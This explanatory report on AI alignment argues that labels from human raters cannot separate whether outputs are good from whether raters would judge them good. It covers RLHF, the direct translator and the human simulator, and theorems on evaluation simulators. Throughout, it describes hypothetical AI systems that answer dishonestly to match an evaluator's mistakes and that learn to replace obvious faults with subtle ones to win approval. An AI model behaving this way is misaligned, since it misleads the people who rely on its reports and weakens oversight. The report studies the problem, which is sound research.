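# Why labels from human raters cannot separate reality concepts from appearance concepts

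## Labels, raters and the two concepts

Developers often train AI systems on human judgments. A person reads an answer, watches a robot or tries out a program, and marks the result good or bad, and the system learns to produce results that earn good marks. People can misjudge results, but the training record may contain no examples where they did. A system that learned to track whether results are good would then fit the record exactly as well as one that learned to track whether people judge them good. This is a problem in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is an influential statement of the problem, and later work has proved parts of it as theorems.

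### From a judgement to a training signal

A *rater* is a person who judges an output or outcome, and a *label* is the record of that judgement on one example, used for training. The best-known way to turn such labels into behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards whatever earned more of it. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but an explanation or a summary has no built-in score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that human preferences matter so much for language models because fixed metrics capture the quality of text badly.

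The method has three steps. First, raters see two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because numerical scores from people tend to be inconsistent, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, and because choosing between two answers is less work than writing an ideal one. Second, developers train a *reward model*, usually itself a language model, to predict the choices. It assigns a number r(x, y) to output y for prompt x, and the standard formula, named after Bradley and Terry, turns the difference between two such numbers into a probability:

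P(rater prefers y to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)])

If two outputs have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is 50 per cent, and if the first leads by 2, it is about 88 per cent. Training adjusts r to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Third, developers train a second system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Developers use a reward model because paying people to read outputs is expensive, and the model can score millions of outputs that no person has read.

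*Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, traces the method to 2017, when Paul Christiano and others trained Atari players and simulated robots from pairwise preferences. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes two of the variants developed since. Direct preference optimisation drops the reward model and trains the final system directly on the pairs, but the raters' choices remain the only source of information. Constitutional AI has a model criticise and revise its own outputs against written principles, so it needs fewer human labels and depends more on the principles.

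*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats raters' choices as noisy, partial observations of an underlying utility function. That description is accurate as long as the utility function is understood to be the one that best predicts those choices. If raters regularly prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the fitted function will give the wrong answer the higher value and still fit the data very well.

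A label is *rater-derived* if a rater's judgement determines it, either directly or through a model trained to predict such judgements. It is *rater-independent* if something else determines it, such as a measured result or a machine-checked proof. The *training distribution* is the range of cases from which developers draw their examples, together with how often each kind of case occurs.

### Two concepts in one example

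In this report, a *concept* is an internal variable of a trained system that takes one value in some possible cases and another value in all the rest. The system need not be aware of the concept or have a word for it. Because the definition covers every possible case, two concepts that match on everything anyone has ever labelled are still different concepts if they differ in any other case.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use code review as an illustration in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. A reviewer labels programs "working" or "broken", and a system learns from the labels. Suppose one program takes any date between 1950 and 2150 and returns the day of the week. It works if it returns the right day for every date in that range. The programmer has treated every year divisible by four as a leap year, but 2100 is not a leap year, so every answer from 1 March 2100 onwards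 is off by one day. The reviewer skims the code, tries twenty dates between 1990 and 2030, finds the answers correct and labels the program "working".

The *reality concept* is whether the program works, and the *appearance concept* is whether the reviewer would judge that it works. Here the program is broken, but the reviewer would judge that it works. A case where the two concepts differ like this is a *divergent case*. A correct program may also be divergent if its style is so baffling that the reviewer thinks it is broken.

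The appearance concept also tracks a fact, but one about the reviewer: how far down the page she reads, which dates she tries, whether she remembers the rule about century years. This fact is hypothetical too, since it covers programs she will never see. Friedl and colleagues describe the underlying asymmetry in terms of *observable* variables, which an agent can access directly, and *latent* variables, which it must infer. The reviewer observes the source code and the output of her tests. Whether the program is right for all 73,000 or so dates is latent for her, so her label records an inference. Christiano, Cotra and Xu make a similar distinction between two ways a system might answer questions. A "direct translator" answers from its own model of what happened, while a "human simulator" answers by predicting what a person would conclude.

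### Whose judgement?

"What a rater would say" is ambiguous between at least three appearance concepts: what this particular rater would say, what a typical rater would say, and what an ideally informed rater would say.

A statistical model of labelling shows how the first two relate. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow from survey research and psychology the idea that an observed response is a true value plus error, and they divide the error into parts:

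observed label = true label + difficulty of the item + stable tendency of the rater + passing noise

The sum holds on a continuous scale, which a further function turns into categories such as "working" and "broken". One example of stable tendency involves the claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures, which a rater with medical knowledge marks true on both occasions and a rater without it marks false on both. Passing noise can make a tired rater get an easy question right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday. Removing the noise leaves roughly what this rater would say, and removing the rater's own tendencies as well leaves roughly what a typical rater would say. The effect of the item's difficulty remains, because it misleads everybody.

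Chew and colleagues estimated the size of these parts on 500 pairs of sentences, each labelled by four people who judged whether the second sentence followed from the first. Error varied most from item to item (a standard deviation of 0.74), much less from rater to rater (0.30) and least from occasion to occasion (0.22). Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a wrong label. Hiring more raters would therefore help average out personal quirks and lapses but leave the largest part of the variation untouched. The study counted a label as wrong when it departed from the inferred consensus, so a mistake that all four raters shared would have been counted as correct. This means the study can measure how far individual raters stray from the typical rater, but not how far the typical rater strays from the facts.

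The idea of an ideally informed rater has a long history in philosophy. On full-information accounts of the good, a person's good is what she would want for herself after taking in, with both intellect and imagination, her circumstances and the lives open to her (Norlin 1995, reviewing a paper by Connie Rosati). Alignment researchers have proposed similar idealisations. Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH* tries to define "a human's enlightened judgment" in terms of a person who can consult a machine that perfectly imitates her own answers. The imitated person has such a machine too, and so on.

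Of the three appearance concepts, this one is closest to the reality concept, because most divergent cases come from ignorance and the ideal rater is less ignorant. A reviewer who knew the century rule and had seen the output for every date would reject the calendar program. But we have to specify how informed the ideal rater is. The philosopher Crispin Wright asked when judgements determine facts and when they only track them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities*, he warned against defining good conditions for judging as whatever it takes to judge correctly, because it is then trivial that judgements under those conditions are correct. If we define the ideal reviewer as someone who knows whether the program works, the appearance concept becomes the same as the reality concept. If we define her as someone with a month to spare, a full set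 of tools and a thorough knowledge of calendars, the definition is no longer trivial, but she can still be wrong.

Nobody can collect labels from an ideal rater, because she would need every relevant fact, including those no one has discovered. Anyone who had those facts could write the correct label without consulting her. Real raters have limited time and tools, and only the knowledge they happen to have. Developers can give them more time or better tools, including AI assistance, but the labels will still record what real people say when they are better equipped.

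### When the judgement helps to make the fact

All this assumes that there is something for the rater to be wrong about, as there plainly is with programs. Wright tests such cases using a contrast from Plato's *Euthyphro*. Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all and only pious acts, but Socrates thinks the gods love an act because it is pious, while Euthyphro thinks it is pious because they love it. Wright takes Euthyphro's side on colour, holding that the judgements of normal observers in normal light determine what is red, but Socrates' side on shape. A surface may look square to every careful observer, but if someone measures the sides and finds them unequal, the surface is not square.

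Whether a program works, like whether a surface is square, does not depend on what reviewers think. Anyone can run the program and compare its output with the specification, and if the result contradicts a reviewer's opinion, the opinion is wrong. A calendar program that shows 29 days in February 2100 would still be wrong if a thousand reviewers had passed it, because that month has 28 days.

Jokes are a harder case because human responses may partly determine what is funny. In *What's So Funny About That?*, Kieran Setiya discusses the philosopher David Shoemaker's view that the funny is whatever a developed, refined and unobstructed human sense of humour would find amusing. If that is right, no independent measurement can overrule those responses, but a rater can still be wrong. Someone who doesn't know the poem a joke parodies won't be amused, and his label will be a poor guide to whether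 the joke is funny. Setiya adds that a lot depends on what counts as refinement or obstruction, and that amusement has to be apt, since a person who laughed at everything would not have the best sense of humour. Chew and colleagues allow for a more personal standard, with a model that gives each rater a truth of their own. Two raters may apply different thresholds when judging whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive, and each may be consistent. The model still allows for mistakes, since a rater who regards sarcasm as offensive may fail to notice some.

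People dispute whether particular policies are wise, and some doubt that political questions have correct answers at all, as the philosopher David Estlund notes in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*. Wright's test does not settle whether they do. He argues that moral qualities behave like neither colour nor shape, because a competent judge of them must already have sound moral views, and who has those is itself a moral question. But whether a policy is wise also depends partly on facts. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) gives the effect of minimum wages on unemployment as an example of a question on which informed people disagree without obvious error. Even if the disagreement is reasonable, employment will rise or fall regardless of who wins the argument, and a rater who approved the policy because she expected employment to rise can turn out to be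 wrong.

The problem arises only where a rater's judgement can be wrong. If developers only want to please a particular rater at the moment she judges, her sincere verdict is the target and there is no second concept. For jokes, the gap is narrow between the verdict a rater gives and the one she or others would give with attention and the right background. For programs, bridges, medical treatments and the factual side of policy, the gap can be much wider, and it grows with human ignorance of the subject.

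### What it means for labels to separate two concepts

Labels *separate* two concepts if some label fits one but not the other. Four versions of the calendar program illustrate this.

| Program | Reality concept | Appearance concept |
|---|---|---|
| Right for every date, clearly written | working | working |
| Crashes on opening | broken | broken |
| Wrong from March 2100 | broken | working |
| Right for every date, baffling code | working | broken |

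Labels on programs like the first two cannot separate the concepts, however many are collected. A label on the third or fourth program must separate them, because there are only two possible verdicts and the label has to match one concept and not the other. Which concept it matches depends on where the label came from. For the third program, the reviewer's label of "working" fits the appearance concept, while "broken", obtained by checking every date against a reliable calendar, fits the reality concept. Labels that separate the concepts may therefore rule out the one the developers wanted. The definition is also slightly idealised, since raters make random mistakes and one odd label among thousands is weak evidence against either concept.

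Comparisons fit the same scheme if the case is a prompt with two answers and the verdict is which answer is better. Friedl and colleagues define a counterpart for training objectives in general. They call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if exactly the same ways of behaving are optimal for both on every distribution available for training.

Even if labels separate the two concepts, they don't determine which one a system trained on them will acquire. Whether the labels separate the concepts also depends on the training distribution. If one program in 10,000 is a divergent case, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 10 per cent chance of containing at least one, and a sample of 10,000 has about a 63 per cent chance. If the distribution contains no divergent cases, no number of labels will separate the concepts.

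## The argument when raters make no mistakes

A system may end up tracking what raters would say even if every label in its training set is correct. A developer who worries about raters' errors may try to build such a set by keeping only the examples her raters can judge with confidence. The simplest version of the argument supposes that she succeeds and the set contains no divergent cases.

### The premises

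The argument needs three premises:

1. Every label is a rater's verdict on the case.
2. On every training example, the verdict is correct.
3. Training scores a system only on how well its outputs fit the labels.

In the code reviewer example, let A(x) be her verdict on program x, R(x) whether the program really works, and L(x) the label. By the first premise, L(x) = A(x) for every labelled program. By the second, A(x) = R(x) for every program in the training set. So all three are equal on the training set. A system that outputs R and a system that outputs A therefore give the same answers there and get the same score, the best possible. By the third premise, the labels affect training only through that score, so they cannot make training favor one system over the other. If training reliably produces one of them, something other than the labels must be the cause, perhaps a bias toward simple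 solutions or what the system learned before it was trained on labels.

Developers usually test a trained system on examples they have held back. If the held-back programs come from the same distribution and the same reviewer labelled them correctly, both systems get perfect scores. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) make the general point in *Alignment via Generalization* that the standard guarantees of learning theory connect performance on a sample to expected performance under the same distribution and the same loss function (the formula that scores errors). These guarantees don't cover a different distribution, or a goal that the loss function expresses badly.

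The first premise does not hold everywhere. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua treat formal mathematics as the exception, since a sound proof checker accepts only valid proofs, which are what the developers want. Ordinary code has no such checker, so a program can pass every test its developers supply and still fail on an input nobody tried. The second premise makes the developer's task easier than it really is, since real raters make mistakes. The third is true of ordinary training, but it would be false if developers could look inside a system and reward it for using the right variable.

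Reward models give some idea of how much preference labels leave open in practice. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 of them. Their accuracy was almost the same on data like the training data, but they diverged on other data. When two models started from different pretraining runs, they gave their highest scores to different answers out of 16 more than half the time. The labels had therefore not settled which answer was best, though the disagreement doesn't show which model, if either, tracked quality. The raters surely made some mistakes, so this does not test the case where raters make none.

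### Why another label cannot refute the appearance concept

Collecting more labels can distinguish the two concepts only if some of the labels are on divergent programs, and the reviewer's label on such a program favours the wrong concept. Her label is her judgement, A(x), so only the appearance concept predicts it correctly.

So a new label from a rater can contradict the reality concept, but never the appearance concept that matches that rater. When she passes the faulty calendar program, training penalises a system that tracks reality for correctly judging the program faulty.

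The word "matches" matters here. Suppose a second reviewer knows the rule about century years and labels the same program "broken". Her label refutes the concept "what the first reviewer would say" and leaves the reality concept standing. It also fits "what the second reviewer would say", and the combined labels of both fit "what the assigned reviewer would say". Bringing in better reviewers does eliminate some appearance concepts, but each reviewer brings one of her own that her considered labels cannot contradict. (If she clicks the wrong button, the label contradicts it, but a stray click is no more use to the reality concept.)

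A developer who throws out doubtful examples keeps wrong labels from counting against the reality concept. But she also removes the only programs that could have counted against the appearance concept, if she had found out some other way whether they worked.

Paul Christiano examined this policy in a 2021 blog post, *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. He imagined training one AI both to make money and to answer questions about the world, with training answers only for questions that people can answer reliably. Suppose the AI buys a stock because it has inferred from a month of talks between executives that a merger is coming. Its owner would like to hear about the merger and the talks. Both "answer honestly" and "predict how a human would answer" fit the training answers, but a human who didn't know about the talks would not mention them. Christiano reported that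 many of the optimists he had spoken to expected sufficiently smart models to generalise honestly. They may be right, but the labels are no evidence for this forecast about what training favours.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

Later that year Christiano and colleagues described in more detail how a system could come to answer in one way or the other. Their system, which guards a diamond in a vault, has two parts. A predictor learns to predict what a camera will show after a series of actions. A reporter shares the predictor's internal workings and answers questions in human language, and developers train it on answers that people gave after watching the video.

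In a concrete version of the argument, both the predictor and the human reason with *Bayes nets*, networks of variables linked by probabilistic dependencies. The two nets need not contain the same variables. The human's might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space.

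The *direct translator* uses the predictor's variables to search the points in space for the diamond, then sets the human's variable to match. It therefore reports what the human should believe. The *human simulator* takes from the predictor only what a person would have seen, the video and the list of actions. It then reasons from that evidence as the human would and reports what she would believe.

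Suppose the same two systems review the calendar program, and both work out that its leap-year check lacks the exception for century years. Asked whether the program works, the direct translator uses that finding and answers "no". The human simulator predicts that the reviewer would skim the source code and be satisfied by the twenty test results, so it answers "yes". Both systems contain a variable that tracks the bug, but the human simulator's answer is controlled by its prediction of the reviewer's judgment instead. Making a human simulator more capable will therefore not by itself turn it into a direct translator, and may only make it better at predicting the reviewer.

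If people judge every training example correctly, the two reporters give the same answers on those examples and have the same loss. Gradient descent adjusts a network's numbers step by step to reduce its errors, and Christiano and colleagues thought it was not obvious which reporter it would find. They also noticed an asymmetry between the two, in that the human simulator is "in some sense the correct way to produce labels". A human produced each label by watching the video and writing down her conclusion, and the simulator repeats that process.

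They counted a training method as a failure if it could possibly produce a human simulator. Their research works like a game in which a builder proposes a method and a breaker looks for one coherent scenario, however unusual, where it fails. That standard suits people who want a guarantee, but it leaves open how often real training would go wrong. The two terms are still in use. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses the distinction to motivate a method that trains language models under oversight of varying quality, in the hope that they will behave when deployed as they would for an ideal evaluator.

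### The theorem of Friedl and colleagues

Friedl and colleagues turned this worry into a theorem using *causal influence diagrams*, which are sets of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. Some variables describe the world, some are decisions, and one is the utility, the quantity that training rewards. An arrow into a variable that describes the world represents an influence on it, while an arrow into a decision represents information available when the agent decides. A *policy* is the agent's rule for making a decision from that information. Together, the diagram and a policy determine the probability of every outcome.

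Friedl and colleagues first give the example of an AI that answers questions about the weather. It receives a report with the temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine affects all three, but nobody has measured it. The developers see the same report, so they can check an answer about temperature and give a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. They cannot check an answer about sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the utility. Friedl and colleagues make it a general rule that the training objective may depend only on variables that the developers observe. This rule formalizes the first premise.

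The world can also change. The diagram represents this as a *distributional shift*, which replaces the probabilities of some variables, for example when the reports start coming from a hotter country or the wind gauge jams and always reads zero. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a map that assigns a policy to every such distribution, and call it *robustly capable* if each policy achieves the highest expected utility available. If the reward depends on the real wind, a robustly capable agent will stop repeating the jammed gauge's reading and estimate the wind from everything else it knows.

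A *training strategy* consists of a training objective, a procedure for sampling data from the distributions available for training, and an algorithm that turns the data into a trained agent. The developers hope for an honest agent, meaning one that gives the answer it considers most probable. An honest answer can still be false, as when a football referee trusts a linesman who is right 99 per cent of the time and repeats one of his wrong calls. Friedl and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that the honest answer and the true answer are the same when the agent is capable enough and has enough information to determine the answer. Such an agent's honest report on whether a program works is therefore correct.

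The central result has two steps. The first, Lemma 1, is about objectives in general, not honesty in particular. Suppose a training environment is ambiguous between the intended objective U and some other objective V, so that the same policies are optimal for both throughout training. Suppose also that on some other distribution, every policy that is optimal for V scores very badly on U, and that the training strategy may output any agent that is robustly capable on the training distributions. Then the strategy may output an agent that pursues V outside those distributions with no loss of skill.

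An agent that is optimal for V on every distribution is also optimal for U on the training distributions, because any policy that is optimal for V there is also optimal for U. The agent is therefore robustly capable on those distributions by the developers' measure, so the strategy may output it. On the other distribution, the agent still follows a policy that is optimal for V, and by assumption every such policy does very badly by U.

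The second step, Theorem 5.2, applies the lemma to evaluators. The diagram now has an extra variable, the evaluator's best guess, and the utility is 1 if the AI's answer agrees with that guess. In the paper's code-review example, an AI learns from a human engineer's labels and later meets snippets with failures too subtle for her to find. Let U reward the answer that is most probably true, and let V reward agreement with the engineer. Her labels are correct on every training snippet, so U and V reward the same answers there. For example, both reward "broken" if a snippet crashes at once. On the subtle failures, however, U rewards "broken" and V rewards "working", so the lemma applies and the training strategy may output an *evaluation simulator*. This is a broader name for the human simulator, since the evaluator could also be a committee or a piece of software.

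The divergence is large only if the evaluator often makes mistakes on the new distribution. One subtle bug among a million snippets would barely lower an agent's average score. But the definition of a distribution allows a batch of programs that mostly share one bug, and a developer who moves from payroll software to calendars could encounter one.

The theorem's most important assumption is that the training strategy is *indifferent* between robustly capable agents. Friedl and colleagues mean that, for all the developers know, the algorithm may return either of two such agents. Equal scores are not enough to make a strategy indifferent, because an algorithm can reach the same one of two equally good solutions every time. Developers with solid evidence that their algorithm always finds the honest agent would not be indifferent, and the theorem would not apply to them. The paper's abstract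 shortens this condition to "depends only on agent behaviour", which a reader could easily take to cover all training on labels. Developers cannot remove the indifference just by demanding more skill. A rule that continues training until the agent is capable enough excludes weak agents, but the honest agent and the evaluation simulator both pass it.

The danger remains even though Friedl and colleagues make several more assumptions that help the developers. They suppose that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, so that "does the program work?" means the same thing to both. Christiano and colleagues made no such assumption, and much of their report concerns the difficulty of translating between two sets of variables. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes, that every question is about the value of one variable,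 and that the evaluator reasons from a correct model of the world.

The theorem shows only that training "may" output the evaluation simulator. It gives no probability, so it would be true whether this happened in one training run out of two or in one out of a billion. In a companion result, Theorem 5.1, "may" becomes "must" when the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training. When raters make no mistakes, the likelihood depends entirely on what the algorithm favours.

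### What selection does to rare cases

Even if the two concepts differ only on unusual programs, the difference may matter, depending on what a developer does with the system's verdicts.

Suppose the reviewer has labelled 1,000 programs, 400 sound and 600 visibly broken, and was right about all of them. Both concepts fit all 1,000 labels. The developers then set a harder task and generate 100 candidate programs:

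| Candidates | Number | Reality concept | Appearance concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2 | working | working |
| Flawed but convincing | 10 | broken | working |
| Visibly broken | 88 | broken | broken |

The developers ask the trained system which candidates work and install one of those at random. If the system tracks reality, it approves only the two sound programs. If it tracks appearance, it approves 12 programs, 10 of them flawed, so the developers have an 83 per cent chance of installing a flawed one. The system that tracks appearance still judges 90 of the 100 candidates correctly, which would look respectable in an evaluation.

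The filter raises the chance that a candidate is sound from 2 per cent, for one picked blindly, to 17 per cent, for one that looks right. But it also lets through only the flawed programs that the reviewer would approve, whereas she would notice the flaws in most blind picks and send them back.

The 88 visibly broken programs make no difference to the result. If s candidates are sound and f are flawed but convincing, then

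P(flawed | looks right) = f / (f + s)

Generating more candidates of the same kind multiplies s and f by the same factor, so this ratio doesn't change. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same obstacle when using software tests as the judge. They had language models write programs until one passed a benchmark's standard tests, then ran the passing programs through a much larger set of hidden tests. Repeated attempts could not reduce the chance that a passing program was wrong, and weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free, because problems that take many attempts tend to be hard ones where false passes are common. With a sound proof checker, f is zero, so more attempts can only help.

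If one program in ten had been a convincing failure when the reviewer was labelling, the chance of a random sample of 1,000 containing none would be less than one in 10^45. Something must have changed since then, and in the example it is the difficulty of the task. A more capable program-writer could have the same effect by making fewer obvious mistakes.

Selection alone can also have this effect. Suppose that one candidate in 5,000 is flawed but convincing and one in 25,000 is sound. The appearance concept is then right about 99.98 per cent of candidates, and a random sample of 1,000 has about an 82 per cent chance of containing no divergent case. If the developers generate 100,000 candidates and keep those that look right, they can expect to keep about 20 flawed programs and 4 sound ones, which is again 10 flawed programs in every 12. Most of the programs they install are therefore of a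 kind that probably didn't appear in the labelled data.

Training a system on a reward model's scores exerts the same pressure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the feedback comes from one distribution of responses but the optimised system produces another, and that strong optimisation can pick out the examples where the score does not match the quality. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) analyses a reward with two parts, one that reflects whether an output is acceptable and one that reflects a spurious feature correlated with acceptability in the preference data. If that correlation no longer holds when the system is in use, optimising the reward can shift outputs towards the spurious feature. In a small example in the paper, this lowers the true rate of acceptable outputs, although the reward looked predictive in training.

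*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured the effect of selection on real programs. A small language model wrote 16 programs for each of a set of coding problems, and a model acting as judge chose the one it judged best without seeing any test results. With one candidate, the judge's approval rate exceeded the true pass rate by 20 percentage points. With 16 candidates, the gap was 59 points. The share of chosen programs that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27 to 29 per cent. The judge was a small language model, so the figures do not carry over to human reviewers, but they show that a judge's approval rate can become very high while the programs it chooses hardly improve.

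A judge's overall record may not reveal this. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives the example of four answers to one prompt, with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge scores all four equally, the choice is random and the expected quality is about 0.74. The same judge's scores may still correlate well with quality across a dataset, because they separate easy prompts from hard ones. The developers with 12 convincing programs face a similar problem, since the verdicts don't distinguish the two sound programs from the rest.

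### Why image classifiers work anyway

Many rules fit any finite set of data, just as infinitely many curves pass through any ten points. Yet image classifiers trained on labelled photographs can recognise cats that were not in their training data. Why, then, should reality and appearance concepts be harder to separate than other pairs of concepts?

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a blog essay by AI Optimists, makes a forceful version of the objection against a related claim, that training will probably produce scheming AIs because so many kinds of schemer would score well. The essay applies the same reasoning to a network that learns four-digit addition from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible sums, and of all the functions that fit the 992 examples, the share that gets even half of the other sums right is too small to compute with ordinary tools. The network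 learns to add, although by that reasoning it should fail. Researchers have also deliberately trained networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training avoids these networks, even though they often lie close to the ones it finds.

This is a good reply to anyone who infers from "many bad solutions fit" that a bad solution is likely. The three premises do not support that inference, and it is not part of Theorem 5.2. The premises are consistent with training that strongly and reliably favors the reality concept.

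But the success of ordinary training is not evidence of that preference either. The addition network succeeded on held-back sums from the same distribution as its training data, but the reality concept and the appearance concept both succeed on held-back programs from the same distribution. Similarly, a classifier that agrees with human labels on new photographs may be tracking cats or what people would call a cat. Few people care which, because people are rarely wrong about cats.

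When an image classifier learns the wrong concept, people can usually find out. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a cow detector whose training photographs all show cows in grassy fields. It may learn to rely on the grass and then miss a cow standing on sand. The cow on sand serves as a divergent case, since "cow" applies to it and "grassy field" does not. But any rater can see that it is a cow, so once the developers think of the problem, they can photograph cows on beaches, label them correctly, and quickly rule out the wrong concept.

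In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied such failures in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and the prediction of illness from health records. In each field, they found that models with equally good scores on held-back data could behave differently on specially designed tests, even when the models differed only in an arbitrary choice such as the random numbers used to start training. So the objection somewhat overstates how well labels and ordinary training do together. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing models explicitly for the behaviour that matters, which works when somebody knows the right answers to the test.

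Only the divergent cases can separate the reality concept from the appearance concept, and the rater gets those cases wrong. If the developers grade by her labels, the human simulator passes and the direct translator fails. To grade these cases correctly, the developers need another source for the right answers, and for hard enough tasks they may not have one.

Selection also greatly changes which cases turn up. A cow detector is mostly run on ordinary cows, because nobody photographs a million scenes and keeps the ones it scores highest. But when developers train or choose a system for approval, the process keeps whatever earns approval, including outputs that don't deserve it.

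An example in the AI Optimists essay, taken from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, illustrates this. A frog snaps at small black dots in the air, which in its world are mostly flies. Fodor asked whether the frog is aiming at flies or at dots, since both descriptions fit everything it does. The essay agrees with the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, who thinks there is no precise fact of the matter, and adds that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. Snapping at dots feeds the frog as long as most of the dots are flies. But if somebody bred dots for their power to make frogs snap, without caring whether the dots were edible, the frog could starve even while snapping at every dot.

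## What systematic rater mistakes add

Real raters make mistakes, and the harm depends largely on whether a model can predict them. Suppose the code reviewer judges every program correctly but clicks the wrong button one time in twenty, at random. A system that tracks whether programs work will match about 95 per cent of her labels. No other system can do better on new programs, because nothing about a program shows whether she will misclick. For any recognisable kind of broken program, about 95 per cent of the labels will be "broken", so the most common label is still correct.

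Now suppose she never misclicks, but one program in twenty has a subtle fault such as the missing century rule, and she passes all of those. The system that tracks reality still matches 95 per cent of her labels, but a system that has learned what she overlooks matches all of them. There are no correct labels for the subtly faulty programs to offset the wrong ones, and having her label more of these programs only adds more wrong labels.

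Rater errors often have a pattern of this sort. Chew and colleagues point out that some items are harder for everyone and some raters are consistently less reliable. A model that can recognise a difficult item may therefore partly predict where the labels will be wrong. They add that methods for coping with bad labels often assume random flips, because researchers don't understand well what really causes labelling errors.

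### When learnable mistakes make dishonesty optimal

Given everything the AI can observe when it answers a question, one answer is the most likely to be true, and one is the most likely to be the evaluator's. Friedl and colleagues say the evaluator makes learnable mistakes if these two answers differ anywhere in the training distributions. By Theorem 5.1, every robustly capable agent is then dishonest.

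In the proof, the AI earns 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's and 0 otherwise. Suppose it examines a calendar program and can infer that the program is almost certainly broken, but that the evaluator has a 90 per cent chance of judging it to be working. The answer "working" earns 0.9 on average and "broken" earns 0.1. A robustly capable agent always chooses the answer with the highest expected reward, so it answers "working". Under the theorem's conditions, such an agent also has an accurate model of the world, so its best guess is that the program is broken. Its answer contradicts that guess and is therefore dishonest under the paper's definition.

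Unlike Theorem 5.2, this result does not assume that training is indifferent between capable agents. When the evaluator makes learnable mistakes, the honest agent no longer earns the highest reward, so the algorithm has no tie to break.

Some patterned mistakes fall outside the definition. If the reviewer misses the century fault 40 per cent of the time, "broken" is still her most likely verdict, and honesty still earns the most reward. But the reward model that best fits her labels gives programs with this fault a 40 per cent chance of approval, and programs that crash on opening almost none. A system trained to raise that chance would learn to replace obvious faults with subtle ones.

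The theorem covers only agents that are exactly optimal on the training distributions, and real networks only approximate this. If 5 per cent of the labels contain learnable mistakes, an honest system gets 5 per cent less than the maximum reward, and training strongly pushes the network to close that gap. If only one label in 10,000 does, an honest system gets 99.99 per cent of the maximum, and training may end before the network learns to get the rest. A real network may also lack the information to predict the reviewer. The theorem also assumes that the AI's answer affects only its reward, but people act on what a chatbot tells them.

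The formal version of the theorem requires optimality only on a training distribution, so it determines the agent's answers only there. At least two kinds of system give the required answers. One predicts the reviewer's verdict on every program. The other tracks whether programs work and has memorised the exceptions where the label was wrong. If a program has a new kind of fault that the reviewer would miss, the second system may still answer correctly.

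### The cost of exceptions in bits

One way to compare these two systems is by the length of their descriptions. The *minimum description length* principle favours the model with the smallest total of

bits to describe the model + bits to describe the labels, given the model

Suppose that 50 of the reviewer's 1,000 labels are wrong. A truthful model needs a list of those 50 exceptions, and specifying which 50 they are takes log₂ C(1000, 50), or about 280 bits. A model of the reviewer that predicts all 50 mistakes needs no list, so its total is shorter if the model itself takes less than 280 bits more to describe than the truthful model.

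The reviewer model can miss some of the mistakes and still have a shorter total description than the truthful model. If it predicts 40 of the 50 mistakes and makes no new ones, it needs a list of 10 exceptions, which takes about 78 bits. Its total description is then shorter as long as the model itself is less than about 200 bits more complex than the truthful model. If the mistakes are random, it cannot predict any of them, so it needs the same list as the truthful model despite its extra complexity.

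With 100,000 labels and the same error rate, the truthful model's list has 5,000 entries and takes about 28,600 bits, while the description of the reviewer's habits stays the same length. If that description takes 5,000 bits, roughly the information in 600 characters of plain text, the truthful model has the shorter total up to about 17,500 labels, after which the reviewer model's total is shorter. More data of the same kind therefore strengthens the case for the appearance concept.

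Neural networks do not add up description lengths, so these figures show a tendency and cannot predict what a given network will learn. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested the idea by training language models from scratch on mathematical problems, half of whose solutions were wrong. The measure was the probability a model gave to the correct solution, as a share of the total for that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. A model that merely reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50 per cent. Models with 474 million parameters scored as follows:

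| Source of the wrong solutions | Share on the correct solution |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 54.9% |
| One false rule, applied consistently | 49.9% |
| Varied errors that a digit in the problem predicts | 43.4% |

The models gave less weight to errors they could not predict, but they did not discount a consistent false rule. The lowest figure may partly reflect a general loss of confidence, since the correct solution still held about 65 per cent against the wrong solution that the training data would have contained.

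Another of Krestnikov's experiments counts against a literal reading of the bits. The false rule used a table of stored constants, and Krestnikov lengthened the table from 1 entry to 64. If models penalised long descriptions, the correct solution should have gained, but its share went from 55.6 to 51.3 per cent in models with 86 million parameters. Predictability mattered in these experiments, and length as such did not. (The 55.6 per cent is also an exception to the pattern in the table, since a rule with one constant is a consistent false rule, and Krestnikov has no explanation for it.)

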